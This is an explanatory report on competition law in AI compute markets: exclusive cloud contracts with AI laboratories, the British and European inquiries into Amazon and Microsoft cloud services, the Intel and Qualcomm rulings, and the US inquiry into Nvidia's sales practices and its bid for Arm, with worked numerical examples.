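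A laboratory reserves all of A's free capacity, and A promises to supply no other laboratory. The contract covers 18% of all compute but 60% of the compute still available to rent. The 60% figure is the better measure for a rival that needs capacity next year, because the rival cannot use chips that are already taken. A company's share of the whole cloud business, the kind of figure British and European authorities have studied, would be even less useful than the 18%, because much of that business runs on ordinary processors.

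Whether the remaining compute is enough also depends on how the rival plans to use it. If it wants 100 units to answer users' questions, it can rent 80 from B and 20 from C. If it needs 100 units in one place to train a model, neither company has enough, although 120 units remain free. A plaintiff therefore has to specify which kind of compute is scarce and show that the other sources are inadequate for that use.

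How long a rival is shut out depends partly on the length of the contract. If B opens another 200 units after ten months, a one-year contract with A delays the rival by ten months at most. A contract that also gives the laboratory first claim on everything A builds for the next five years could keep the rival out for much longer. So could one that ends only when the laboratory's systems can earn $100 billion. But if chips become plentiful in the second year, even a long contract may no longer keep the rival out.

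If the promise runs the other way, as it did in Bryant, A can sell to anyone but the laboratory must rent only from A. The laboratory needs 240 units to serve its subscribers properly, and A supplies all 180 that it has free. Because the laboratory cannot rent the other 60 from B, its subscribers get slower answers. But B can sell those 60 units to another chatbot developer, whose users get faster answers, so the total compute serving chatbot users does not fall.

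The subscribers' theory depends on A withholding compute. Suppose A supplies only 100 of its 180 free units and leaves the other 80 idle. Without the exclusivity, the laboratory could have rented another 120 from B and C, for a total of 220. With the exclusivity, it is 140 units short and can't rent more elsewhere. If A instead uses the 80 units for its own chatbot, total output is the same as before, but A has weakened a competitor by controlling its supply. A court would then have to ask whether A's chatbot is a good enough substitute for the users who lost out.

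All these situations look alike from the outside, because in each one the laboratory delays products, limits its users and complains about a lack of compute, as OpenAI did. To tell an ordinary shortage from a deliberate one, a plaintiff needs the cloud company's records of how much capacity it had and what it did with the capacity it didn't give the laboratory.

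## British and European inquiries into Amazon and Microsoft cloud services

Private plaintiffs such as the ChatGPT subscribers start with little access to a cloud company's records of its prices and capacity, but competition authorities can demand them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft for almost two years and concluded in July 2025 that competition was not working well. The European Commission opened its own investigations that November, and a year later it was close to bringing both companies' cloud services under the DMA. Both authorities concentrated on ordinary business customers, who share only some of a frontier laboratory's problems.

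### The British findings

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, referred cloud services to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in October 2023 for a market investigation, in which the CMA looks for features of a market that harm competition and does not have to show that anyone broke the law. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the CMA's summary of its final decision, defines two markets, each covering the UK and the European Economic Area: infrastructure services, which provide processing, storage and networking, and platform services, which provide tools for building and running applications. British customers spent £10.5 billion on the two in 2024.

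| Provider | Infrastructure, 2024 | Platform, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Those shares would probably be too low for an American court to call either leader a monopolist. The CMA still found that Microsoft and AWS each had significant market power. Both had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, a new entrant would have to sink large sums into data centres, and fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. The evidence on prices was less clear, because some had risen and others had fallen. The CMA noted that prices 5% too high would cost British customers about £500 million a year, but this was an illustration, not an estimate of any actual overcharge.

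The CMA gave two main reasons why customers stay with their cloud provider. Providers charged egress fees for moving data out of their systems. Customers also faced technical barriers, because each cloud has its own features and interfaces, staff learn to use only one, and an application split between two clouds can run slowly.

Few of the customers interviewed for the CMA thought the fees unfair, and their descriptions ranged from a "necessary evil" to a "cost of doing business", according to ITPro's *CMA review reveals conflicting views on UK cloud competition*. This is consistent with the finding, because customers with no plans to leave have little reason to resent a fee for leaving, and the fee may be one reason they have no such plans.

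### What it costs to leave

This hypothetical example shows how customers become locked in. A laboratory pays Cloud A $600 million a year and stores 50 million gigabytes of training data and saved models there. Cloud B offers the same service for 10% less. To switch, the laboratory would have to pay Cloud A an exit fee of 5 cents a gigabyte. Sixty engineers, who each cost $500,000 a year, would need six months to adapt its software. To avoid interruptions, the laboratory would also keep half its usual capacity at Cloud A for two months after it starts paying Cloud B.

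The second customer in the table is a video archive, which has a small bill and a great deal of stored data.

| | Laboratory | Video archive |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cloud bill | $600 million | $1 million |
| Stored data | 50 million GB | 4 million GB |
| Exit fee | $2.5 million | $200,000 |
| Engineers' time | $15 million | $100,000 |
| Paying for two clouds at once | $50 million | $50,000 |
| Total cost of moving | $67.5 million | $350,000 |
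| Yearly saving at B | $60 million | $100,000 |
| Time to recover the cost | 13.5 months | 42 months |
| The same without an exit fee | 13 months | 18 months |

Abolishing the exit fee lets the archive recover its costs two years sooner, but the laboratory only two weeks sooner. This fits the CMA's finding that the fees most affect small customers and those that use the cloud mainly for storage. The laboratory has far more data than the archive, but it spends so much on processors that the fee is trivial by comparison.

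A spending commitment could matter much more. If the laboratory has promised to spend $600 million at A next year, it owes that money whether it stays or leaves, so a $60 million saving can't justify the move. But if its need for compute doubles, it can keep its promise to A and buy another $600 million worth from B at the 10% discount. After paying to copy its data and adapt its software, it is still $42.5 million better off in the first year. A fast-growing laboratory can therefore give a rival cloud a lot of business without leaving its current provider.

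### Microsoft's software licences

The CMA's third concern applied only to Microsoft. Many businesses depend on Microsoft products such as Windows Server and the database program SQL Server, which they can run on Azure or on a rival's cloud. AWS and Google pay Microsoft for the right to offer this software. The CMA found that, for some products, they could pay more than Microsoft charged some of its own cloud customers for the finished service. They passed at least part of this cost on to their customers. Microsoft also withheld certain products from them, and in most cases customers could not use licences they already owned on AWS or Google's cloud.

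The CMA called this partial foreclosure, meaning that AWS and Google could still compete for these customers but less effectively. Its estimates of the two companies' profit margins were consistent with that conclusion, though it did not treat margins as decisive. It also found that customers ran some of the software disproportionately on Azure. In the earlier interviews, Azure customers generally denied that licensing had affected their choice of cloud, although one said Microsoft made some services cheaper on its own cloud. The difference in usage is probably better evidence than the interviews, because a manager may not know how much of a quoted price is a licence fee.

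### AI chips and AI demand

The CMA uses the term "accelerated compute" for computing provided by specialised processors of the kind used to train AI models. Microsoft and others had argued that AI was transforming the cloud business. The GW Competition & Innovation Lab's *The Regulation of the Cloud Market in the UK* also criticised the CMA for leaving accelerated compute out of its analysis.

The final decision largely rejected this point. The CMA found that accelerated compute was not a substitute for ordinary infrastructure and that its few buyers were mainly AI developers. Microsoft, AWS and Google earned growing but still relatively small revenues from selling access to AI models. AI had a limited influence on which cloud customers chose, though the CMA expected this to change.

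These findings all concern whether AI was changing competition for ordinary cloud customers. The CMA did not decide whether a laboratory looking for thousands of AI processors has enough suppliers to choose from. It observed only that Microsoft, AWS and Google were strong in this business, partly through their partnerships with AI developers, and that other cloud companies were significantly weaker.

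### Voluntary changes in the UK

At the end of the cloud inquiry, the group that ran it recommended that the CMA's board prioritize investigating Microsoft and AWS for "strategic market status." Under a 2024 law, the CMA can give a company this status in a particular digital activity and then impose rules of conduct on it.

The board decided otherwise on 25 March 2026, and the CMA announced the decision six days later. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists the steps the two companies offered instead. Both would waive exit fees for British customers for at least 180 days after a customer decided to switch, even if the customer moved only one service. They would charge no more than cost for transfers by customers who use several clouds at once. They also agreed to link their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

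Customers get the new terms on fees as contractual rights, but the CMA has no order to enforce if a company falls short. The law firm Macfarlanes called the decision a surprise and asked whether the CMA was making too little use of its powers. The board had already said that this route was faster and that it could still open a formal investigation. By October 2026, the CMA reported that switching fees had gone and that the companies had begun connecting their data centres with rivals', starting with Google's. It also said that barriers remained and promised another update in spring 2027.

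The CMA had seen no material progress on Microsoft's licences, however. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, and on 16 October it proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status for that software. It must decide by February 2027. A designation would not itself change any licence terms, since the CMA would still have to design and justify each rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained about the lack of a firm timetable for action on licensing, according to ITPro's *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*.

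### The European investigations

The European Commission announced three investigations on 18 November 2025, in *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025). Two concerned whether AWS and Azure should be designated under the DMA, and the third concerned whether the DMA's existing duties suit cloud services.

The Commission normally presumes that a large company's service is a gateway between businesses and consumers if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. These thresholds suit an app store, which deals with both groups directly. They are harder to apply to AWS, because a streaming company may be a single AWS customer with millions of viewers who never open an AWS account. AWS looks small if the Commission counts only account holders, but including everyone who uses a website that runs on AWS might cover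 most people in Europe, and AWS has no obvious way to do that without counting the same people many times.

The DMA also allows the Commission to designate a service that misses the thresholds. On 25 June 2026, the Commission took the preliminary view that AWS and Azure both qualified, according to its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). It cited their size, investment, high switching costs and long-held lead. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* puts AWS's share of the European market at 30% and Azure's at 25%.

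The Commission also said that AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor in how customers choose a cloud. Eleven months earlier, the CMA had found that AI played a limited role. Both may be right, since the CMA expected AI to become more important, but the Commission's announcement included no figures to support its claim. Microsoft objected that the Commission had overlooked the growth of Google's cloud and its Gemini models. The objection has some merit, because the more AI influences customers' choice of cloud, the harder it is to justify leaving out a company with its own leading models and chips.

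Amazon and Microsoft would have six months after designation to comply. They would have to make it easier for customers to move data and connect services from other companies, and they could not freely favour their own products. Fines can reach 10% of global turnover (Maruccia, *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*). The practical effect would depend partly on the third investigation. The DMA's drafters mainly had consumer platforms in mind, and a rule against ranking one's own products first, for example, does little to help a company move a database.

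*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the decision was already in draft, but the decision was delayed. According to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, Reuters sources on 30 November 2026 expected it within weeks and said the companies would also face unspecified new conditions. Amazon maintains that competition in Europe is healthy and that the DMA would overlap with other rules. One of those rules, the EU's Data Act, already limits what cloud companies can charge for data transfers.

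### The American inquiry

The FTC opened an investigation into Microsoft's licensing under the Biden administration. The investigation covers whether Microsoft locks in customers by tying its office software to its cloud, according to *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026). The FTC's separate inquiries into AI partnerships had not led to a complaint by May 2026.

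The British findings would give the FTC useful evidence, but the FTC would have to prove a violation, whereas the CMA needed only to show that the licences harmed competition. Charging more for Windows Server on a rival's cloud isn't strictly a tie, because the customer can still buy the software without Azure. Where Microsoft withholds a product from AWS altogether, it could invoke the lenient American law on refusals to deal.

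### Laboratories as cloud customers

The market share findings apply least well to AI laboratories. If accelerated compute is no substitute for ordinary infrastructure, Microsoft's 30–40% share of ordinary infrastructure indicates very little about its power over a laboratory. The findings on exit fees and switching also apply poorly, because moving a laboratory's data costs little relative to its cloud bill, and its growth gives it new business to offer providers every year. OpenAI added Google and Oracle as suppliers after Microsoft loosened its exclusive contract, and Anthropic has close ties to both Amazon and Google. Cloud companies can fairly cite these cases as evidence that laboratories are not locked in to one provider.

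Technical barriers to switching clouds still matter for a laboratory, even though it has plenty of skilled engineers. Amazon and Google rent out chips of their own design, and software tuned for one of these chips needs further work to run efficiently on another. Nvidia's processors are available from many clouds, so a laboratory that relies on them can move more easily between cloud companies, but it also depends more on Nvidia.

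MicroScope's *CMA turns spotlight on Microsoft software ecosystem* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded to the CMA by describing a competitive market with rivals including AWS, Google, Oracle and other entrants. His argument is stronger for AI compute than for cloud services in general, because specialists such as CoreWeave, which mainly rents out AI processors, don't need to offer the hundreds of other services that a bank might want from its cloud. But they still need chips, power and a great deal of capital, so the CMA's finding about the cost of entry probably applies at least as strongly to AI compute.

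The CMA cleared discounts for committed spending because rival clouds could profitably compete against them. That reasoning may not hold for an AI laboratory, because a rival that can match the discount still cannot sell processors that another customer has already reserved. The CMA also found no present harm from cloud credits, the free or prepaid usage that providers give to attract customers, but warned that harm could arise if the credits grew or changed in scope. The Azure credits in Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI were already very different from a free trial for a small business.

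Microsoft's licences may affect an AI laboratory's sales, though they hardly affect the cost of training a model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell assistants to offices that already use Word, Excel and Teams, and Microsoft can build its own assistant, Copilot, into those programs. If the CMA designates Microsoft, it plans to examine whether competing AI products can work with that software on equal terms.

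## Chip suppliers' terms: Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia

An AI laboratory that switches cloud providers may still depend on Nvidia's chips. American officials are investigating whether Nvidia uses that dependence to keep customers away from competing chips. Two older cases show how courts judge a dominant chip maker's terms. The European Commission fined Intel in 2009 for rewarding computer makers that avoided AMD's processors, and the FTC sued Qualcomm in 2017 over how it sold modem chips for phones. On appeal, the Commission lost most of its case and the FTC lost its entire case.

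### Intel's loyalty rebates

Intel and AMD both made x86 processors, the type that ran Windows on personal computers. The Commission found that Intel had abused a dominant position in the worldwide market for these chips and fined it €1.06 billion. According to Mondaq's *No clarity on exclusivity rebates*, Intel gave rebates to computer makers such as Dell, HP and Lenovo, and to the retailer MSH, on condition that they bought all or nearly all their processors from Intel. It also imposed "naked restrictions" on them, which directly limited sales of computers with AMD chips.

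A rebate lowers the price, which normally helps buyers, but it can exclude a rival if the buyer has to buy most of its supply from the dominant firm anyway. Suppose a computer maker needs 1,000 processors (the numbers here are invented). Intel charges $100 each, with a 10% rebate on every chip if the computer maker buys all 1,000 from Intel. The computer maker's customers insist on Intel in 700 of the machines, so AMD can compete only for the other 300, the "contestable" part of demand.

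Buying everything from Intel costs $90,000. Buying only 700 chips from Intel costs $70,000, because the computer maker loses the rebate on those too. AMD must therefore supply the remaining 300 for no more than $20,000, or $66.67 each. It has to offer a discount of a third to match Intel's discount of a tenth. In general:

effective price = list price × (1 − rebate ÷ contestable share) = $100 × (1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.30) = $66.67

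| Contestable share of purchases | Highest price AMD can charge |
|---|---|
| 50% | $80.00 |
| 30% | $66.67 |
| 20% | $50.00 |
| 10% | $0 |

The as-efficient-competitor test compares this effective price with the dominant firm's own costs, usually the amount per chip that it would save by not making the contestable chips. If Intel would save $60 a chip, a rival with the same costs could sell 300 chips at $66.67 each at a profit. If the contestable share were 20%, the rival would have to charge $50 and would lose $10 on every chip. The rebate passes the test if the contestable share is above 25% and fails if it is below.

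A small error in estimating the contestable share can therefore reverse the result, as can an error in estimating how much of the rebate the buyer would lose. If Intel withdrew only half of the rebate, the effective price at a contestable share of 20% would rise from $50 to $70, and the rebate would pass the test.

The Commission had presumed that loyalty rebates were anticompetitive, but it also ran the as-efficient-competitor test, and Intel challenged the calculations. The EU's General Court rejected Intel's appeal in 2014, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled that judgment in 2017 and sent the case back. In 2022 the General Court annulled the Commission's findings on rebates and the entire fine. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment on 24 October 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court*, 2024).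 According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Intel judgment more than one way to skin a rebate*, the Commission had relied on its presumption and its test results without properly considering Intel's evidence against them.

Lawyers disagree about what remains of the presumption. Steptoe's *Our take on Intel's billion dollar fine overturned* says it no longer exists, while Norton Rose Fulbright thinks the wording of the judgment leaves some room for debate. The difference may be small in practice, because a dominant chip maker accused of buying customers' loyalty will almost certainly submit its own economic evidence, and the Commission will then have to answer it.

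The test can also fail to protect young chip makers. It measures whether a rival with the dominant firm's costs could match the offer, but a newcomer often has higher costs because it sells few chips. A rebate that an equally efficient company could match might still keep a newcomer too small to reach that efficiency.

### Paying to delay AMD's computers

The findings on Intel's "naked restrictions" survived the appeals. Intel paid computer makers to cancel or postpone machines containing AMD processors (Macfarlanes, *Intel saga may finally be at an end*) and limited the channels through which they could sell them (A&O Shearman, *Loyalty rebates a final word from the European Court of Justice*).

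In September 2023 the Commission imposed a new fine of €376,358,000 for these restrictions on HP, Acer and Lenovo. On 10 December 2025 the General Court upheld that decision but cut the fine to €237,105,540. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025) attributes the cut to the relatively small number of computers affected and the 12-month gap between some of the restrictions. Either side then had two months and ten days to appeal on points of law.

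The Commission did not need to calculate an effective price for these payments. A rebate at least gives the buyer cheaper chips, but a payment to postpone a competitor's product only deprives the public of that product. An email offering a cloud company money, or earlier delivery of scarce chips, in return for postponing its AMD service would therefore be much stronger evidence against a chip maker than a volume discount.

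### "No license, no chips"

Qualcomm sold modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks, and owned patents that every phone maker had to use to meet cellular standards. It had promised to license those patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Under its "no license, no chips" policy, it sold modem chips only to phone makers that had already licensed the patents. These phone makers paid Qualcomm a royalty on each phone, even those with another company's modem. Qualcomm did not license the patents to competing chip makers.

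Judge Lucy Koh of the federal district court in San Jose ruled against Qualcomm in 2019. She found that phone makers accepted excessive royalties because they could not risk losing their chip supply, and that the excess worked as a surcharge on competitors' modems. The FTC (2020) quoted her conclusion that Qualcomm had "strangled competition" for more than a decade.

An example with invented numbers illustrates her reasoning. Suppose a phone maker will pay at most $30 for a modem and a license to Qualcomm's patents combined. If the royalty is a fair $5, a competitor can charge up to $25 for its modem. If that modem costs $15 to make, the competitor can earn up to $10 on each one. If the royalty is $12, the competitor can charge at most $18 and earn at most $3. Qualcomm's modem business faces the same price limit, but Qualcomm collects the extra $7 in royalties. The competitor has less money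 to design its next chip.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed Judge Koh's decision in August 2020 and vacated her injunction. It held that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its competitors, and that charging a high price is not in itself a violation. *Two Errors in the Ninth Circuit's Qualcomm Opinion* (Cotter, 2020) criticised other parts of the decision but found these two conclusions unsurprising. The court also held that the FTC had to show harm to competition in the markets for modem chips, and that harm to phone makers was not enough because they were Qualcomm's customers. Phone makers owed the same royalty whichever modem they used, so the royalty gave them no reason to prefer Qualcomm's.

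That last point doesn't answer Judge Koh's question, because a royalty can leave a phone maker's choice unchanged and still reduce what a competitor earns from each sale. But an excessive royalty would reduce competitors' earnings in the same way if Qualcomm owned patents and made no chips, and a dispute about the royalty would then belong mainly to patent and contract law. Gleklen and Hedge (2020), in *Ninth Circuit Reversal of FTC's Qualcomm Win Highlights the Limits of Antitrust*, treat the decision as a limit on antitrust enforcement in this kind of patent licensing.

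Qualcomm had also made large payments to Apple in return for Apple's business. Judge Koh treated these agreements as exclusive dealing. The appeals court saw some merit in that description, but found that the agreements had not substantially foreclosed competition. Intel had not been a viable alternative until 2014 or 2015, and the second agreement had delayed Apple's move to Intel by a year at most. Apple had also ended the agreements before the FTC sued, so there was no remaining conduct for an injunction to prohibit.

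### What is known about the Nvidia inquiries

The Justice Department has investigated Nvidia since the Biden administration. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies it got subpoena from the U.S. DOJ* reported that Nvidia had received a civil investigative demand, although the company denied in September 2024 that it had received a subpoena. The department uses such demands to gather documents and testimony before deciding whether to sue.

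Reuters reported in late October 2026 that the investigation was continuing. In NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, two unnamed people say officials have asked about Nvidia's sales practices, investments and acquisitions, and about pressure on customers. Semafor also reported an antitrust investigation on 12 November, hours after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, though the inquiry had begun long before he resigned. Semafor did not explain what the investigation covered, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*.

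As of late October 2026, the Justice Department had an antitrust investigation into Nvidia that might lead to no action. Reports in November and early December mentioned no complaint. Online claims that the United States has already sued Nvidia under the antitrust laws are mistaken.

China's competition authority has gone further, but on a narrower subject. In 2020 it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, subject to conditions, including that Nvidia give competitors information about new Mellanox products within 90 days of receiving it. Engadget's *Chinese regulators are investigating NVIDIA for potential antitrust violations* reported that the authority opened an inquiry in December 2024 into whether Nvidia had broken the conditions. Insider.gr's *Η Κίνα εμβαθύνει την έρευνα στη Nvidia για παραβάσεις της αντιμονοπωλιακής νομοθεσίας* reported that, after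 a preliminary investigation, the authority said Nvidia had violated both the 2020 decision and China's antitrust law, and announced a further investigation.

The preliminary finding that Nvidia broke a merger condition provides little evidence about whether it excludes competing chip makers elsewhere. Engadget also placed the inquiry in the context of the trade war, because it began shortly after Washington tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China.

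### Which chips belong in the market

One starting point for defining the market is the Chinese authority's 2020 review, which considered GPU accelerators, the processors Nvidia sells for AI work, separately from interconnect equipment and high-speed Ethernet adapters. The British finding that accelerated compute is no substitute for ordinary cloud infrastructure also supports excluding ordinary processors from the market.

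It is harder to decide whether the market includes the chips that Google and Amazon design. Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators to outside buyers, and these are often called merchant chips. Google and Amazon use many of their chips in their own data centres and rent some of that capacity to others. In an invented example, Nvidia supplies 68 of every 100 units of accelerator capacity, other merchant chip makers supply 12, and Google's and Amazon's own chips supply 20, half of which the two companies rent out.

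| What the market includes | Total units | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant chips only | 80 | 85% |
| Merchant chips and the rented half of Google's and Amazon's | 90 | 76% |
| All accelerators | 100 | 68% |

An 85% market share would clearly be high enough for Nvidia to have a monopoly, though a plaintiff would still have to show barriers to entry. A 68% share would be close to the minimum of 65% or 70% that courts have generally required.

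The right market definition depends on who is buying. A laboratory that rents compute may be able to use Google's chips through Google's cloud, which could limit what it pays for Nvidia's. But renting from Google, a competitor, is no substitute for a cloud company that wants to own the processors in its data centres. A plaintiff could therefore propose a narrow market for cloud companies and a wider one for laboratories.

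Software also affects the market's boundary. If a laboratory would need months to adapt its programs to Google's chips, a 5% rise in Nvidia's prices may not make it switch. But a laboratory that already runs its models on both companies' chips could respond within weeks. Records of how such laboratories divide their work when prices change would be better evidence of the boundary than technical specifications.

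A shortage makes the hypothetical monopolist test less informative. When customers are waiting for every chip, a seller that raises its price by 5% may lose one buyer and immediately find another. Almost any group of accelerators would then qualify as a market, even if the high price came from a temporary lack of manufacturing capacity. An economist would need evidence from a period without a shortage, or a credible estimate of how buyers would behave in one.

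Nvidia could reasonably argue for the widest market definition. Reuters cites the processors Google designs with Broadcom, and AMD's billion-dollar deals with laboratories and cloud companies, as competition for Nvidia. But the government could reply that this argument commits the Cellophane Fallacy, because a company may have designed its own chip only after Nvidia's prices rose above the competitive level.

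### Priority for loyal customers

Officials have examined accusations that Nvidia delays orders from customers who also use competing chips. In a shortage, earlier delivery can be worth more to a customer than a discount. Giving some customers priority can also exclude a competitor without changing any price, so the ordinary version of the as-efficient-competitor test would not detect it.

The test can be adapted. Suppose a cloud company can get 800 accelerators from Nvidia if it buys nothing from AMD, but only 600 if it buys 300 chips from AMD. Each Nvidia accelerator earns the cloud company $10,000 more than it costs. If the company buys from AMD, it loses 200 Nvidia chips and $2 million in profit, or $6,667 for each AMD chip. Without this penalty, it would buy an AMD chip that earned even $1,000 more than it cost. With the penalty, buying that chip would leave the company worse off, even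 if Nvidia charges everyone the same prices.

If Nvidia made customers lose their place in its queue for buying a competitor's chips, a case against it would avoid the problem that defeated the FTC in the Qualcomm case. Qualcomm charged the same royalty whichever modem a phone contained, but Nvidia's penalty would apply only to customers that bought from a competitor, so it would directly affect their choice of supplier.

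The best evidence would be Nvidia's records of orders, promised dates and deliveries. An economist could use difference-in-differences to compare waiting times for customers that began buying AMD chips with those for similar customers that did not. The comparison would need to account for the size and date of each order. It would also need to account for whether the customer's data centre was ready, because a supplier has a good reason to send scarce chips first to a customer that can switch them on.

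Delays alone would not establish foreclosure. The government would have to identify customers that reduced or cancelled orders from competitors, and add up those customers' share of the market. It would also have to show that the competitors could have supplied them. AMD may have lost few sales to pressure from Nvidia that year if it had already sold everything its manufacturer, TSMC, could make for it. The pressure could still have discouraged AMD from reserving more capacity for the next year.

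### Chips sold with networking equipment

A large AI model runs on thousands of processors, and networking equipment carries data between them. Nvidia sells both. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had been accused of making cloud providers buy the two together, and that officials wanted to know whether users of competing processors paid more for networking. According to Reuters, officials have since explored whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of AI chips to customers that also bought Groq processors and Nvidia's networking equipment. Groq is a start-up whose technology Nvidia licensed in 2025.

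Processors and networking equipment are both goods, so a plaintiff could challenge a tie between them under section 3 of the Clayton Act as well as the Sherman Act. The plaintiff would need to show that some customers want the products separately and that Nvidia used its power over processors to force them to take both. If Nvidia had refused orders for processors alone, that would be direct evidence. High sales of the combination would not be enough, because many customers may prefer products that Nvidia has already tested together.

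Nvidia might sell processors and networking equipment separately but charge less for the two together. Suppose it charges $100 for processors, $20 for networking equipment and $108 for both. A competitor that sells only networking equipment has to make up for the $12 discount the customer would lose, so it can charge no more than $8. If the networking equipment costs Nvidia $10 to make, an equally efficient competitor would lose money at that price. The Ninth Circuit applied a similar calculation to bundled hospital services in a 2008 case involving PeaceHealth.

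The two practices alleged in the Tom's Hardware report would harm different competitors. Forcing buyers of Nvidia's processors to buy its networking equipment too would exclude other makers of that equipment. Charging users of AMD's processors more for networking would make it harder for AMD to sell processors. The government would therefore have to prove foreclosure separately in each market.

### Software and money for customers

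Software written for Nvidia's chips may protect its position much as applications protected Windows. Such a barrier could be evidence that Nvidia's market share will last, but it is not illegal. A chip maker ordinarily has no duty to make its software work on a competitor's chips.

In the Microsoft case, the D.C. Circuit found nothing unlawful in Microsoft developing its own version of Java, which ran faster on Windows but was incompatible with the original. But it condemned Microsoft for misleading developers into thinking that the programs they were writing would run on other systems. A similar case against Nvidia would need evidence of deception, a contract against supporting other chips, or a change that impaired competitors without improving the product.

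To help measure how much Nvidia's software discourages customers from switching chips, the government could collect data on how many hours laboratories have spent moving models to other chips and how much speed the models lost afterwards. Tom's Hardware claims that a data centre using software from Run:ai, a company Nvidia bought, can't really use other makers' processors. A technical test could show whether that is true and whether the limitation existed before the purchase.

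Nvidia also invests in companies that buy its chips. The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq* compares Nvidia to a central banker for Silicon Valley that channels money to customers. An investment does not exclude competitors merely because some of the money returns to Nvidia as chip orders, since a lab with more cash might also buy from AMD.

It matters more whether the investment depends on the laboratory buying only Nvidia's chips. Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion, on condition that the laboratory buys all its accelerators from Nvidia. The laboratory plans to buy $30 billion worth of accelerators and could realistically buy $6 billion worth of them from competitors. The extra $2 billion amounts to a discount of less than 7% on all the purchases, but a competitor would have to cut its price by 33% on the $6 billion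 to match it. If the laboratory gets the $2 billion whichever chips it buys, competitors don't have to match it.

Investigators would therefore need the investment agreement, an independent valuation of the shares and any promises about future purchases, including informal ones. A contract may allow a laboratory to buy other companies' chips while emails show that Nvidia will release its next payment only if the laboratory doesn't buy them.

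### When the government forbids the sale

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, so Nvidia sometimes refuses a customer for reasons unrelated to competition. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* describes one example. American investigators suspected Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of helping to transfer chips to China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The timing suggests the export inquiry led to the refusal, although Nvidia may have had another reason of its own.

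Antitrust investigators should compare the date of each refusal to sell with the date and scope of the export rule. If Nvidia turned away a Texas customer for buying AMD chips, a ban on exports to China would not explain the refusal. The ban might even leave more chips for American customers, unless Nvidia had to use its manufacturing capacity for other products.

Export controls also affect how competition in China should be measured. If American law keeps Nvidia's best processors out of China, a Chinese competitor may gain sales without making a better chip, so a fall in Nvidia's market share would not show that its contracts had been harmless. Conversely, if a merger condition required Nvidia to supply a product that the US government later banned it from exporting, its failure to deliver would not show that it had chosen to exclude anyone.

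The American export investigations are separate from the antitrust inquiry. In early December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department was not investigating Nvidia over illegal chip exports, according to Report's *Минюст США не расследует незаконный экспорт чипов в отношении Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia had received subpoenas as a source of information about suspected smuggling by others. Blanche's statement did not clear Nvidia of the antitrust allegations.

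## Acquisitions and minority stakes, from Nvidia and Arm to Microsoft and OpenAI

The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia covers the company's acquisitions as well as how it treats customers. Owning a supplier that rivals depend on can give a company the same power over them as an exclusive contract, but without an expiry date. The FTC made that argument in 2021, when it sued to stop Nvidia from buying the British chip designer Arm. Authorities have had more trouble with partnerships between cloud companies and AI laboratories, in which the larger company takes a minority stake or hires the staff without buying any shares.

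### Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm

Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to chip companies, including Nvidia and many of its competitors. Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm from the Japanese group SoftBank for $40 billion. The FTC filed a complaint against the deal on 2 December 2021, after a 4–0 vote.

Nvidia and Arm did not compete, so the deal would not have increased anyone's market share. It was a "vertical" merger, between a supplier and its customer, and such mergers can lower prices. Two separate companies each add a profit margin to the price of the final product, whereas a merged company may earn more by dropping one margin and selling more. Skadden's *FTC Sues To Block $40 Billion Nvidia Acquisition of Arm* (2021) reports that the FTC had withdrawn its guidelines on vertical mergers that September, by three votes to two, partly because the majority objected to how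 they treated this benefit. The unanimous vote on Arm suggests that the case was strong even by the older, more lenient standard.

The FTC's case depended on Arm's neutrality. Arm earned more when more companies used its designs, so it had reason to help every licensee succeed, and people in the industry called it the "Switzerland" of semiconductors. Under Nvidia's ownership, some of those licensees' success would have come at its owner's expense. The FTC alleged harm in three worldwide markets where Nvidia and its rivals all relied on Arm:

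- processors for advanced driver assistance in passenger cars, such as automated lane changing;
- SmartNICs, networking products that make data-centre servers more secure and efficient;
- Arm-based central processors, or CPUs, for cloud companies.

The third market was narrow because it excluded the CPUs that Intel and AMD sold for data centres. Those CPUs use a different design family, x86, and Nvidia said they dominated the business. The public complaint did not include Nvidia's share of any of the three markets.

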